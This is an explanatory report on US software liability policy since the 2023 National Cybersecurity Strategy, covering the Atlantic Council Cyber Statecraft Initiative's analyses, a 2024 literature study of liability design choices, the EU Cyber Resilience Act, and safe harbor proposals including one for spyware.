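# The Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative on software liability after the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy

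## The 2023 strategy's liability proposal and the Initiative's first response

Software liability is a software vendor's legal responsibility for harm caused by security flaws in its product. Vendors in the United States have had very little such liability. In its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration called for a law that would hold vendors liable for insecure software, with protection for those that develop their software securely.

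The Cyber Statecraft Initiative, a program of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council that works on geopolitics, technology and security, was among the groups that took up the proposal. It had already held a public panel on the subject in November 2016, the Atlantic Council's *Cyber Risk Wednesday* (2016), which asked whether software liability was the "worst possible idea except for all others". The organizers pointed out that a carmaker may owe damages when a manufacturing defect causes a crash, while nobody owes anything when a software defect crashes a computer, and asked what happens when a software defect crashes the car. From 2023 the Initiative returned to liability with two annotated readings of government documents, an essay on unresolved questions, a study of the literature and a proposal about spyware.

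### Why vendors seldom pay

Suppose a parts distributor runs its warehouse on inventory software that the vendor shipped with a flaw it knew about and had not fixed. Criminals use the flaw to lock the distributor's systems. The distributor ships nothing for ten days and loses two million dollars in sales.

The distributor's obvious recourse is tort law, which lets a party harmed by a civil wrong sue for damages. (Regulation can also impose liability, and a 2024 Atlantic Council study of 123 writings on the subject treats the two separately.) If the distributor sues for negligence, it has to prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the shutdown. The care the law expects of the vendor is called the standard of care, and leaving a known flaw in place would be good evidence of falling below it. Under strict product liability, the distributor would only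 have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused harm, even if the vendor had been careful. A safe harbor shields a vendor from liability if the vendor proves that it followed specified practices, such as testing its code and repairing known flaws on a schedule.

As the law stands, the distributor would probably recover nothing. The first obstacle is the license. Virtually all software licenses free the vendor from liability, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*, an account of the White House's work on the question in 2024. Policymakers first tolerated these terms to help a young industry grow. Few customers have any leverage over a large vendor or know enough about security to demand better terms, though vendors say customers are free to negotiate. The distributor could not have inspected the program's code before buying it, or compared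 it with a rival's. Vendors therefore have trouble charging for heavy spending on security and lose few sales if they skimp on it.

A court might refuse to enforce the license, but the distributor would still face the economic loss rule, a doctrine in many US states that bars tort claims for purely financial harm. The distributor lost sales, but the attack injured nobody and broke no machinery. The rule leaves such losses to contract law, and the contract here is the license that disclaims them. If the flaw had caused an automated forklift to hit a worker, the rule would not bar the worker's claim.

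Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have been slow to treat software as one. The industry treats it as a service. The Record reported that Congress would probably have to classify software as a product before such suits could go ahead. Legal scholars have argued over these liability doctrines since the 1980s without agreeing on a remedy. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, called the subject a third rail on the day the strategy appeared (Dempsey (2023), in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*).

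### Objective 3.3

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) set out the administration's liability proposal in Objective 3.3. It argued that markets impose too little cost on companies that sell vulnerable products, and often reward them. Too many vendors, it said, ship products with insecure default settings or known flaws and include unvetted third-party code. Because vendors can use their market position to disclaim all liability by contract, they have less reason to test products before release or to make them secure by design, with security built in by the maker instead of left to the customer.

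Under the strategy, responsibility belongs with the "stakeholders most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", which in the warehouse case means the vendor. The drafters said it should not fall on end users or on the open-source developer whose component a company integrates into a commercial product. Open-source developers publish code for others to use and adapt, often without pay, and much commercial software contains it. Under the proposal, the company that sells the finished product would be responsible for the components it included. American law took a similar approach to cars a century ago, when the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable for a faulty wheel that another firm had supplied, a case Dempsey recalled in his article.

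The proposal would require vendors to take "reasonable precautions". The strategy acknowledges that even the most advanced security program cannot prevent every vulnerability, so a flaw alone would not make a vendor liable. The proposal is therefore much closer to negligence than to strict product liability, though neither term appears in Objective 3.3.

The administration promised to work with Congress and the private sector on legislation that would stop vendors with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract" and hold software to higher standards of care in certain high-risk situations. Both provisions are narrower than they first appear. A small vendor without market power could still disclaim all liability. A large one could perhaps satisfy the wording by capping its liability at a year's license fees, since a cap is not a full disclaimer. The strategy defined neither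 market power nor high risk.

The administration committed itself more directly on the safe harbor, saying it would "drive the development" of a framework to shield companies that securely develop and maintain their products. The framework would draw on current best practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which the US standards agency NIST publishes, and would change as tools for writing and checking code improved. The administration also described the safe harbor as a way to begin shaping the standard of care, so the practices that protect a vendor would serve as a guide to reasonable care for courts and companies.

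Objective 3.3 does not address the economic loss rule or specify whether customers, a federal agency or both would bring cases. These are large gaps because a statute could void the distributor's license terms and still leave the distributor without a remedy, unless Congress also gave it a new right to sue or set the economic loss rule aside.

### The Initiative's two markups

The Initiative responded the same month with a markup, its name for an annotated reading of a government document. The ten commenters had backgrounds in government and private-sector security, and included the Initiative's director, Trey Herr, and Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software-testing company Veracode. Their introduction to the Atlantic Council's *How will the US counter cyber threats?* (2023) praises the strategy for paying attention to the market incentives behind insecurity and for aiming to reallocate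 responsibility. They thought its greatest contribution might be getting officials to discuss cybersecurity as a market problem at all. They also welcomed its acknowledgment that software product liability needed attention and that open-source developers needed protection from liability.

They judged the strategy's actionable outputs "fundamentally cautious" and wrote, punning on the legal term, that its discussion of liability "often hews close to safe harbors" and avoids the actions needed to carry out its harder ideas. They wanted an explanation of what causes the market failures, which the drafters had not given. They also thought the drafters paid too little attention to the global business in which vendors and customers operate.

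The text of Objective 3.3 supports the charge of caution, since it contains no deadline and no draft language. But only Congress or the states could create the liability, and the White House alone could only prepare for it. The implementation plan, published in July 2023, was therefore the better test of the White House's seriousness.

The implementation plan disappointed the Initiative. In a second markup, *The National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan*, Herr, Scott and colleagues (2023) credited the White House with naming a lead agency and a timeline for each action and promising to revise the plan every year. They counted the attention to open-source software as a clear win. But they wrote that the White House had "pared down or omitted entirely" the strategy's most difficult goals, including software liability, privacy legislation and a digital identity system, and they found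 an "unnerving absence" of actions meant to shift incentives. The plan pared down liability but did not omit it. ITPro's *US says National Cybersecurity Strategy will focus on market resilience* reported that the plan still included efforts to establish a long-term liability framework.

Herr and colleagues acknowledged that the retreat might reflect a realistic view of a deadlocked Congress. They also noted that many of the plan's timelines ran into 2025, past the next presidential election, and warned, correctly, that a transition would endanger the boldest ideas.

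### What became of the proposal

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that wrote the strategy, held a symposium with legal scholars in April 2024, and a few weeks later its officials met member companies of BSA, a software trade group. Nick Leiserson, then an assistant director of the office, told The Record that the scholars had urged a regime based on tort, while officials were considering "a more regulatory approach", at least for setting the standard of care. He expected the consultations to finish by the end of March 2025 and could not predict what would come next. Herr told the same outlet that the White House was too willing to defer to industry on operational questions, and that a lack of political will made a hard problem much harder.

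The administration's term ended before it could put the liability proposal into effect. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) records that in January 2025 the outgoing director, Harry Coker, said his office had developed policy considerations on liability for its successors and for Congress. CSC 2.0 continues the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that recommended software liability before the strategy did. According to The Record, roughly 80 percent of the commission's 82 recommendations have led to action, but liability is a notable exception.

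Congress has passed no software liability law. The nearest federal bill is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and allow liability claims when they cause harm (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025), but it does not deal with insecure software in general. In *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (2025), Dempsey granted that one would normally assume Biden's call for software liability to be dead, but argued that better software security would serve the Trump administration's own aims for national security, government efficiency and innovation.

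The government could use federal purchasing to promote software security without a new liability statute. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to obtain from each software supplier an attestation, a signed statement that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. A standard form came out in March 2024. The requirement was the closest the government had come to a working standard of care, though it covered only the government's own suppliers. The government could enforce the attestations through the False Claims Act, which the Justice Department was already using against contractors who failed to meet their cybersecurity obligations. Some participants in the liability debate suggested that companies could qualify for a safe harbor through the attestation process.

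The Trump administration ended the requirement in two steps. In his last days in office, Biden had ordered contractors to submit their attestations to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, with supporting evidence and lists of their federal customers. Trump removed those provisions on June 6, 2025, but kept an instruction to NIST to update the SSDF, according to CSC 2.0. The 2022 requirement remained in force until January 23, 2026, when OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded it. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) argued, without giving figures, that the rule "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and ignored insecure hardware.

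Suppliers no longer have a government-wide duty to attest that they follow the security practices, though a future safe harbor could still refer to those practices. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software, and they may still ask for the form or for a list of a product's components. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), written by lawyers at Covington for Inside Government Contracts, advised suppliers not to treat the change as permission to neglect security.

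The White House released a new national strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), on March 6, 2026. It has about three pages of substance, compared with roughly 34 in the 2023 strategy, and its only mention of liability is in a promise to simplify cyber regulations in order to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability", and bring regulators and industry closer together worldwide. "Address liability" is ambiguous by itself, but it probably means limiting what companies can be sued for. The rest of the sentence is about relieving companies, and Cybersecurity Dive reported it alongside the business community's main request, which was for less regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) found no discussion of increased liabilities for US companies in the strategy.

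Two former officials of the cyber director's office differed in how harshly they judged the 2026 strategy. Matthew Ferren, who contributed to the 2023 strategy, told a symposium that the new one kept the earlier effort to harmonize regulations, recast as deregulation, but abandoned the other market measures, including liability reform (National Institute for Public Policy, *Cyber Threats and the New Cyber Strategy for America*, 2026). Leiserson disagreed with little in the new strategy but found little substance in it. He directed his criticism at the end of mandatory attestation, which he called "deeply concerning" (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST Experts Weigh in on the 2026 Cyber Strategy*, 2026).

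In its budget of October 28, 2026, the British government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and to "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, but it is the first of its kind from a British government, according to Martin (2026) in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. It followed the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, and a parliamentary committee's call for ministers to make a voluntary code of practice for software security legally binding. A cybersecurity bill now before the House of Lords places no duties on software developers, although the government acknowledges in its assessment of the bill that buyers struggle to judge the security of what they buy.

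Ministers have not yet named the department that will run the consultation or chosen between giving victims a right to sue and placing statutory duties on vendors. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law for the government, is already doing part of the groundwork. It is consulting until January 14, 2027 on whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 should count software and AI systems as products.

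## The 2024 study of the choices a liability law must make

In January 2024 the Initiative took up the questions that Objective 3.3 had left open. In *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, Hamin, Brackett and Herr (2024) listed the choices that drafters of a liability law would face and tallied the positions earlier writers had taken on them. They covered only vendors' liability for security flaws, excluding harm from algorithmic systems and the liability of organizations that lose personal data in a breach.

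The study began with 171 writings, some found by one expert through a keyword search and the rest drawn from a literature review by a working group on software liability. The researchers excluded 48 that they could not obtain or that were off topic, leaving 123 law review articles, white papers, essays and blog posts dated from 1967 to 2023.

Two coders scored the articles against a list of possible provisions, recording whether each article endorsed a provision, criticized it or only mentioned it. They judged each article as a whole, with no preset examples of what counted as an endorsement, and the study does not report how often they agreed. Hamin and colleagues did not claim that their counts represent the whole literature. Most of the articles dealt with one piece of a liability law, so a low count usually means that few writers addressed a provision, and it is little guide to how many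 would have rejected it.

### Standards and harms

A law can make a vendor liable for falling short of a standard, for causing harm, or only when both have happened. An agency enforcing a regulation can act when a vendor falls short of the standard, even if no harm has occurred, while a tort suit requires harm. The difference is smaller in practice, because agencies often act only after a breach has made the news, and a judge in a negligence case needs some idea of good practice.

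Of the 123 articles, 47 mentioned secure development standards as part of a liability law and 34 endorsed them. That is a lot for this collection, but most of the support is for standards in general. Only 19 articles discussed how vendors should handle or disclose vulnerabilities, and just one discussed code audits or penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system.

The SSDF, which federal suppliers had to attest to until January 2026, shows how broad such a standard can be. It covers a company's security policies, the protection of its code against tampering, and the vetting of components from other firms. Programmers should avoid unsafe functions and choose secure default settings. After release, the company should collect reports of vulnerabilities, fix them according to risk, and look for their root causes. A vendor could do all this and still ship a serious flaw.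 Hamin and colleagues gave the example of Microsoft, which promotes secure development principles but has still had severe incidents caused by flawed design.

The study describes a trade-off between specific and broad security standards. An auditor can easily check a short, specific list, but such a list will miss complicated design flaws. A broad principle such as secure by design covers more, but makes it harder for a vendor to know whether it has complied. Legislators could instead require "reasonable" security and let judges work out the details over years of cases. Judges could then demand more than the industry's usual practice, as a federal appeals court did in 1932 when it held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, which few of their competitors supplied. Legislators can also combine the two approaches by adding a safe harbor or a liability floor, which is a list of practices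 so poor that a court presumes fault.

Harms were among the most popular subjects, discussed in 89 articles. Most writers who addressed which harms should count wanted to include economic as well as physical ones, which would mean setting aside the economic loss rule that blocked the parts distributor's claim.

If a law holds vendors liable only when harm occurs, their liability depends partly on the attacker. It is not obvious that a vendor should owe as much when a foreign intelligence service breaks in as when ordinary criminals do. A harm requirement does scale the penalty to the damage, but the damage varies enormously. In studies collected by CISA, the median cost of an incident ranged from $50,000 to $250,000 and the mean from $400,000 to $7 million, so a few very expensive incidents must account for much of the total. Two equally careless vendors could therefore owe very different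 sums, depending on who attacked their customers.

### The unapplied patch

Customers also affect their own security, since they configure the software, run the firewalls and install vendors' patches. Tort law can already reduce a victim's damages when the victim was partly at fault, a doctrine called comparative negligence. The hard case for software is a customer who is breached through a flaw that the vendor had already fixed.

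If releasing a patch ended a vendor's liability, vendors could ship poor code and overwhelm their customers with updates. Hamin and colleagues pointed out that the organizations with the least money for IT have the most trouble keeping up. But no vendor can write flawless software, and if vendors stayed fully liable after releasing a patch, they would have less reason to release one quickly and their customers would have less reason to install it.

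Forty articles raised the idea that a liability law should take account of the user's behavior. Nine endorsed it, two criticized it, and 29 took no side. Both criticisms are more recent than any of the endorsements. Some writers looked at "patch liability", under which the vendor would pay what its customers spend on installing patches. The user's behavior would come up in many lawsuits, but few writers examined how any of these rules would change what vendors and users do.

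### Who is covered and who enforces the law

Thirty-one articles discussed special treatment for particular sectors, most often healthcare, and just under half of them endorsed it. Such treatment is difficult because a hospital and a flower shop may use the same email program, and its vendor may not know which sector each customer is in. A law could instead single out software that performs certain functions, such as controlling who may log in to a network. It could also exempt small vendors or hold them to simpler standards.

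Open-source developers came up in only nine articles, none of which favored making them liable. Hamin and colleagues had expected this and agreed. Much open-source code comes from hobbyists and academics, who might stop sharing it if they could be sued. Liability might also deter a company's engineers from contributing security fixes. A plaintiff would have trouble choosing a defendant, since a package can contain the work of hundreds of people. Nine articles are weak evidence of a consensus, but these practical objections are strong. Hamin and colleagues preferred to require commercial vendors to vet the open-source code they use, which would also give vendors a reason to help improve it.

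The most discussed question was which kind of tort to use. Product liability appeared in 97 articles and negligence in 95, but product liability had more supporters and more critics. Of the 86 articles that discussed both, only seven endorsed both, and neither theory has gained a lead over the other over the decades. Federal enforcement appeared in 43 articles and has gained support in the past decade. Twelve articles endorsed enforcement by state officials such as attorneys general, and eight supported combining federal enforcement with a right for customers to sue.

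Someone also has to check whether vendors comply. US regulators approve aircraft and medical devices before sale, but Hamin and colleagues thought this unrealistic for all software, which includes video games by lone developers. The few articles that discussed outside audits disagreed about them. Only four mentioned letting vendors certify themselves, and none endorsed it. Yet governments have tended to choose self-certification. The US attestation form relied on it, and European law does so for most products.

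A court awards damages to the victim, while an agency collects a fine. A fine per violation can be trivial for a large company unless each copy sold counts as a violation. Legislators can avoid that problem by tying the fine to the company's revenue.

### What the law is for

Hamin and colleagues thought the law's goal was perhaps the most important choice, because it affects how drafters should make the others. They scored articles on two goals. Forty-one endorsed getting vendors to improve their security. Fifty-six endorsed compensating victims, and another 38 mentioned compensation without adopting it as a goal.

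Suppose a hospital schedules its operations with a program that has a flaw in its login page. The vendor finds the flaw and issues a patch on March 1. The hospital has not installed it by April 1, when criminals use the flaw to copy patient records and lock the schedule. The hospital loses $3 million.

Under a law meant to improve vendors' behavior, an agency would ask how the vendor had built the login page and how fast it had responded. If the vendor had skipped a required test that would have caught the flaw, the agency could fine it, and could have done so in February, before any attack. If the vendor had followed the rules and patched promptly, it would owe nothing. The hospital would get no money either way, and drafters who cared about security overall might also penalize the hospital for its delay.

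A law meant to compensate victims would probably use strict product liability, so careful testing would be no defense for the vendor. The program would still have been defective when sold, despite the patch. The vendor's best argument would be the hospital's month of delay. If the court applied comparative negligence and put 40 percent of the blame on the hospital, the hospital would recover $1.8 million. Drafters who wanted full compensation could rule out that reduction, but the hospital would then have less reason to install the next patch.

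A safe harbor like the one in the 2023 strategy would make the second law more like the first, because a vendor that had followed the listed practices would owe the hospital nothing.

### Whether the counts support the finding

Hamin and colleagues used their counts to test whether writers with different goals favored different provisions. Some of their comparisons use the wrong total. They compared the 41 articles that endorsed better security with 130 others, and the 56 that endorsed compensation with 115 others. Both pairs add up to 171, the size of the collection before they dropped 48 writings. With the remaining 123 articles, the comparison groups should be 82 and 67. The dropped writings may have stayed in the spreadsheet as blank rows.

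| What the article did | With the goal | Without it, as printed | Without it, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed product liability (goal: better security) | 16 of 41 (39%) | 13 of 130 (10%) | 13 of 82 (16%) |
| Cited market failure (goal: better security) | 10 of 41 (24%) | 6 of 130 (5%) | 6 of 82 (7%) |
| Cited barriers to winning lawsuits (goal: compensation) | 35 of 56 (63%) | 8 of 115 (7%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

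The differences are smaller after the correction, but they remain. Articles that endorsed better security were about two and a half times as likely as the rest to endorse product liability, compared with almost four times in the printed figures. If any of the 13 endorsements came from the dropped writings, the true gap would be larger than the corrected one.

Still, the product liability figures are weak evidence that the goal shapes the rest of the law. A writer who argues for a goal is more likely to argue for some means of reaching it than one who only surveys the case law. The same 41 articles were also more likely than the rest to endorse negligence, as one would expect if some writers take more positions than others. The two groups also overlap heavily: 25 articles endorsed both goals, 16 endorsed only better security, and 31 endorsed only compensation. The published counts do not separate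 these groups.

Other results fit the theory better. A majority of the articles that endorsed better security also endorsed development standards, while a majority of the rest did not. The articles that endorsed better security also favored federal enforcement more often, and those that endorsed compensation favored strict product liability over negligence. But support for outside audits was lower among the articles that endorsed better security than in the whole collection, which surprised Hamin and colleagues. The hospital case supports their finding better than the counts do, because the two laws reach different results there regardless of how many writers favor each.

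### The same questions put to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a regulation meant to improve vendors' behavior by setting security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, including products from American vendors. It leaves compensation mostly to a separate directive on defective products, which imposes strict liability. Only individuals can bring claims under that directive, so an injured patient might be able to use it, but the hospital could not recover its $3 million that way.

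A manufacturer can be penalized for breaking the rules even if no one has suffered harm. From December 11, 2027, it must assess a product's security risks and take them into account from planning through maintenance. It may not sell the product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the product must normally have secure default settings. The manufacturer must also keep a list of the product's software components and fix vulnerabilities "without delay". It must provide this support for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for a shorter time.

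The Act partly answers the patching question. Article 6 requires a product to meet the security requirements provided that, "where applicable, the necessary security updates have been installed". The vendor of the scheduling program could therefore point to its March patch. But the Act also requires automatic security updates, switched on by default, where they suit the product. If the vendor should have provided them and did not, it would have contributed to the hospital's delay. Even if the vendor had provided them, the hospital could have switched them off or postponed them.

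The Act is broader in scope than the sector rules common in the United States, though it leaves out many cloud services, as well as medical devices, which have their own EU rules. It would cover the hospital's scheduling program if the hospital installed it on its own computers, but probably not if staff used it only through a web browser.

How strictly a product is assessed depends mainly on its function. Manufacturers of most products may assess their own compliance. For a class of "important" products that includes browsers, password managers and operating systems, manufacturers need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied recognized standards or certification schemes. Firewalls always need an outside assessment or a certificate, as do hypervisors, which let one machine run several operating systems. Smartcards and a few other "critical" products face rules at least as strict.

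Few of the standards are ready. The first to support the Act came out on November 18, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Act only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to that standard.

The European Union's rules on open source came close to what Hamin and colleagues recommended. The Act places no duties on people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, or on developers who make no money from their software. Manufacturers must check the open-source components they use, report any vulnerability they find to the maintainers and share any fix they have written. Foundations and companies that give a project sustained support, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy,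 cooperate with regulators and report some problems.

National authorities enforce the Act and can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security and reporting rules. The maximum is €50 million for a company with €2 billion in turnover and €15 million for any company with less than €600 million, although the authorities must take a company's size into account.

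Stewards are supposed to be exempt from fines, but the exemption as published in November 2024 refers to paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties, and the largest fines are in paragraph 2. This looks like a drafting slip, because the same clause excuses small companies that miss the first reporting deadline, and the fine for missing it is in paragraph 2.

The reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same timetable applies to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. Reports go to national response teams and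 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Manufacturers must also tell affected users. Under the Act, filing a report does not by itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason not to report.

These duties already apply to products that were on the market before the Act. The design requirements will apply to those products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after December 11, 2027, and an ordinary security patch does not count. Hospitals could for many years be running software built before the new rules.

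## Safe harbors and the objections to liability

The European Union has regulators enforce its design rules. American proposals rely more on lawsuits by harmed customers, and they usually offer careful vendors a safe harbor.

### How a safe harbor works in a lawsuit

If Congress let the parts distributor sue for negligence over its ten-day shutdown, the vendor could lose even after following every published standard. Similarly, the tugboat owners lost in 1932 despite doing what most of their competitors did.

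With a safe harbor, the vendor can defend itself by using records such as code reviews, test results and patch dates to prove that it followed the specified practices. It then owes nothing, even if a more careful company would have caught the flaw. If the defense fails, the distributor still has to prove that the vendor was careless.

A safe harbor caps the care the law requires, since a vendor gains no further protection by doing more than the safe harbor requires. A liability floor sets a minimum, and a court would presume fault if a vendor fell below it, for example by shipping every copy with the same unchangeable password. A plaintiff can still argue that a vendor above the floor was careless. If a law has both, courts have to judge the vendors that meet the minimum but don't qualify for the safe harbor.

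How well a safe harbor works depends heavily on who decides whether a vendor complied. If a court decides, the vendor may wait years to learn whether its records were good enough. An agency or outside assessor could certify the vendor in advance, which would make the protection more predictable, but the certificate may be out of date by the time a flaw appears. Either way, the safe harbor's list of practices is likely to influence even companies that are never sued. The law firm Pillsbury predicted in *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* that the 2023 strategy's safe harbor would create de facto security standards, enforced through the courts.

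### Four proposals

The oldest of the four proposals, and the closest to a finished law, is a draft bill in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020), which the commission's staff wrote and the commissioners did not formally approve. Under the bill, users could sue the maker of the finished device or software in federal court. The maker would meet the standard of care if it released a patch within 90 days of a vulnerability being published, reported by an outsider or discovered by the maker itself.

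Users could sue over physical damage, physical injury, or an economic loss above $75,000, so the economic loss rule would no longer block large claims. Users would have to file a technical expert's report identifying the vulnerability and concluding that the company had not met the required standard. No outside body would certify companies.

The 90-day rule is both a floor and a safe harbor. If the inventory vendor had known about its flaw for four months without fixing it, it would owe the distributor the full $2 million. If criminals had struck on day 30 and the vendor had released a patch on day 80, it would owe nothing. The bill excludes any vulnerability that was unpublished, unreported and unknown to the vendor, however careless the programming. Dempsey told The Record that vendors should also be liable for unknown flaws that reasonable coding would have avoided, as carmakers are. The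 bill also lacks a rule on waivers, so a vendor could try to use its license to make customers give up the new right.

The bill limits damages to 15 percent of the company's revenue in the preceding year. A vendor with $200 million in revenue would pay at most $30 million in damages to a customer that had lost $50 million. It would also owe court costs and reasonable attorney's fees, which the text of the bill does not cap, although *404 Accountability not found* (Brackett and Roberts 2025) describes the cap as including them.

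The 2023 strategy left almost every detail of its "adaptable safe harbor" to Congress. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *White House Strategy Prompts Debate Over Secure Software* (2023) thought the plan would give companies a financial reason to build secure products but could also lead to a lot of litigation.

In *Standards for Software Liability* (January 2024), Dempsey argued that liability should begin with the product itself, because frameworks for secure development describe how a company works and are too indefinite to settle liability. He proposed a floor, or minimum standard, drawing on the list of common software weaknesses that the nonprofit MITRE Corporation keeps under a government contract. Flaws the floor did not cover would need a further test of the product, and a safe harbor would let a vendor with a sound development process limit its liability for them.

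The security technologist Bruce Schneier reads the scheme as sorting vulnerabilities into three groups (Schneier, in *On Software Liabilities*). Easy flaws that the vendor should have found and fixed are at one end, and flaws that are hard to find are at the other. Dempsey's floor would make vendors liable for the easy ones even if nobody had reported them, but the Solarium bill would not.

The table compares the four proposals. A dash marks a point that Dempsey's abstract does not address.

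| Proposal | Vendor's duty | Harm covered | Who certifies | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission staff, 2020 | Patch within 90 days | Economic loss above $75,000, physical damage, harm to people | Nobody in advance; the court decides | 15% of the previous year's revenue |
| 2023 strategy | Develop and maintain software securely | Left open | Left open | Left open |
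| Dempsey, 2024 | Avoid listed weaknesses; follow a secure process to earn the safe harbor | — | — | — |
| Brackett and Roberts, 2025 | Detect and notify, share information, offer stronger protection, fix flaws quickly | Harm from spyware makers' tools | An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission | No cap, but certified companies are shielded |

### The 2025 plan for spyware

The Initiative's own proposal covers only spyware, which lets an outsider secretly watch a phone or copy its data. More than 80 countries have reportedly bought it, and the targets often include journalists, lawyers, activists and opposition politicians.

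Victims have had little success suing the companies that make spyware. As of September 2025, no victim's case against a spyware company had reached a final resolution in an American or British court. Many victims never learn that their phones are infected. The companies also change names and move between countries. Candiru changed its name four times between 2016 and 2020. In May 2025 a federal appeals court held that it lacked jurisdiction over NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, and dismissed a suit against the company by the widow of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

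Technology companies have done slightly better in court. WhatsApp won a $167 million jury verdict against NSO in May 2025, more than five years after it sued. Apple dropped its own case in 2024 because it did not want to risk revealing how it detects spyware.

Brackett and Roberts therefore focused on the companies whose products the spyware attacks. Those companies can spot signs of infection across many phones, warn the owners and fix the flaw. Under the plan, Congress would shield them from lawsuits over spyware if they fulfilled four duties.

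A company would have to detect spyware, notify the people targeted, advise them on protecting themselves and help them reach support organizations. It would have to share threat information with researchers, advocacy groups and other companies, under rules that protect users' privacy. It would also have to offer stronger optional protection, such as Apple's Lockdown Mode, which turns off some of a phone's functions to make it harder to attack. It would have to fix flaws quickly, while still testing each patch properly.

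The shield would apply to messaging platforms and mobile operating systems, including the companies that host or secure them. It would cover only harm from spyware makers' tools, not from an ordinary data breach at the same company.

An independent agency, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, would certify compliance and inform the court. Brackett and Roberts wanted to spare judges from ruling on obscure technical questions, and they thought an agency could update the standards more regularly than case law would. They also warned against making companies report victims' identities or technical evidence to governments, since some of them are the spyware makers' customers.

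The plan's weakness is that it rewards phone makers with protection from lawsuits, which is worth little to them until Congress makes those lawsuits easier to win. License terms, the economic loss rule and doubt over whether software is a product already protect them. Brackett and Roberts thought the safe harbor could work alone or as part of a wider liability law, but it would be much more effective as part of one.

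The largest companies also do much of this already. Apple, Google and Meta have all notified users of suspected spyware, and Apple and Google offer hardened settings. The plan would matter most for companies that neglected such measures, because victims and researchers now have little leverage over such companies.

### BSA's support for a safe harbor

The software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against liability for vendors but supported a safe harbor. Days after the 2023 strategy appeared, BSA's policy director, Henry Young, said the group would be "totally on board" with a path to more secure software (Ratnam, 2023, *BSA and Its Members Committed to Secure Software*). In its 2024 agenda, BSA asked governments and industry to explore safe harbors for producers that follow best practices. In its 2025 agenda, it argued that a safe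 harbor would "drive all software producers" to adopt secure development practices, and offered its own framework as an example of the practices that should qualify.

BSA's 2026 agenda no longer mentions a safe harbor, and BSA (2026) does not list one among the priorities in its summary of the 2027 agenda. The most likely explanation is that BSA wanted a safe harbor while liability seemed possible and needed it less after the Biden administration left office.

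Critics say a bill now before Congress would limit liability without creating any. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) in September, after Chinese hackers breached nearly all the major US telecommunications companies. A working group would write voluntary best practices for carriers and their suppliers, and independent assessors would certify the companies that adopted them. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* describes the certification as optional.

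Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, objects that the bill would limit the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to enforce the law against them (EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*). If he is right, companies would gain protection without the new liability that the 2023 strategy paired with it.

### Lost innovation

Martin reported that BSA has argued that liability would stifle innovation. Young told The Record that the more time companies spend thinking about liability, the less they may spend on "higher-value activities". Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, replied that lawsuits had not put carmakers out of business. Industry leaders also said that the market already punishes insecure vendors. Herr cited as counterexamples a couple of companies selling VPNs, which encrypt a user's internet connection.

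Rob Knake, a former deputy national cyber director, accepts part of BSA's argument. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that making companies responsible for every harmful error "will kill off software development". He would shield vendors that had taken basic precautions, such as using the current secure version of an open-source package, and hold others liable. This addresses the innovation argument in its strongest form, as an objection to strict liability. BSA would need other evidence to show that requiring basic precautions does much damage.

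The Initiative had already criticized BSA for arguing without evidence in a dispute over memory-safe programming languages, which prevent certain common mistakes in handling a computer's memory. Google, Apple and Microsoft have attributed more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in large bodies of code to such mistakes. In September 2023 BSA published a paper urging "strategic adoption" of these languages, with more training and careful choices about which programs to convert.

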